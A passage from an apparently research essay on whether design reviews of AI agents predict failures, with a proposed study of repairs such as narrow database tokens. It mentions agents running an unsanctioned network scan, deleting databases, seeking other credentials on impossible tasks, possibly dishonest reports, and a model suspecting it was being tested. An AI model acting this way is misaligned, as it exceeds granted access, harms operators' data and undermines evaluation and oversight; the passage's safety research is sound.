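A supporter of the structural view could reply that prediction is the wrong test, because removing a flaw that every agent has might make all of them safer, even if the flaw can't identify the dangerous ones. When no cars had seat belts, nobody could have used their absence to predict which drivers would die, but fitting seat belts still saved lives.

This reply is sound, but it requires different evidence. A flaw can be harmful even if companies with and without it have equal rates of harm. The ten companies without it may have removed it because their agents do riskier work, which would hide the benefit of removing it. Researchers would have to compare similar agents, or remove the flaw and see what happens. Sometimes the mechanism is clear enough without an experiment. For example, an agent with no access to a live database cannot delete it.

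Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how much work it takes. If it takes a day for each of the 90 agents and prevents five of the nine harmful outcomes, the companies do 18 days of work for each outcome prevented. That is worthwhile if the harm is a lost customer database, but it might not be if the repair also removes a function that people need, as in EchoLeak.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

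A review prevents failures only if someone acts on its findings. OpenAI's staff traced a network scan to agents in June 2026 and let the run continue, and Anthropic knew about the flaw in Claude's web tool while it was still unfixed. A better method of finding flaws would not have helped in either case.

In ordinary software, too, flaws that a review finds may go unfixed. A report published by the Dutch cybersecurity centre (NCSC, 2025) lists obtaining system documents and following up on the results as challenges for organizations that do threat modelling. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected breaches of architecture rules four months later. The architects often changed the model of the system to match the code instead.

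A finding is easier to follow up if it is turned into an automatic test. The shop could write a test that logs in with the agent's database account, tries to delete a dummy order, and blocks the next release if the deletion works. The test would also catch a later change that restores the permission. A similar test could have helped Tymshare's staff, because their compiler was safe until someone gave it a new license. Findings about judgement, such as whether an agent's report is honest, are much harder to turn into a test.

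### A study that could settle the question

To test whether reviews predict failures, researchers would need a large group of agents that had not yet failed. Reviewers would use a fixed checklist to examine each agent's design and the permissions of the running system. They would record their findings and leave them unchanged while the agents worked for a year.

The researchers would compare the reviewers' forecasts with a simple forecast based on how many tasks an agent does, how many tools it has, which model it uses and whether strangers can send it text. If the simple forecast did equally well, checking for anti-patterns would not improve the prediction. The researchers would also have to separately count failures caused by scaffold bugs, planted instructions and harmful choices by the model, because a checklist might predict one kind and not the others.

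A second part would test whether repairing a flaw prevents failures. The researchers would repair the flaw in a randomly chosen half of the agents that had it. They would need about 430 agents in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly failure rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Serious incidents are rarer, so detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 agents in each half. Few companies would leave a known flaw in place for a year for research, so this part may be impractical with real customers' data.

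Testing on copies of real systems would be quicker and safer. Researchers could extend the test suggested for PocketOS by comparing a broad token with a narrow one, two models with different training, and a solvable task with an impossible one. If the narrow token prevented nearly all the deletions with both models, that would support the structural view. If agents given impossible tasks kept finding other credentials, that would support the behavioural view.

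Such an experiment could give misleading results if the agents recognized it as a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected that it was being tested in many of its laboratory runs. The researchers could reduce that risk by copying real files and logs. They would also have to collect the reviewers' predictions before the first run.
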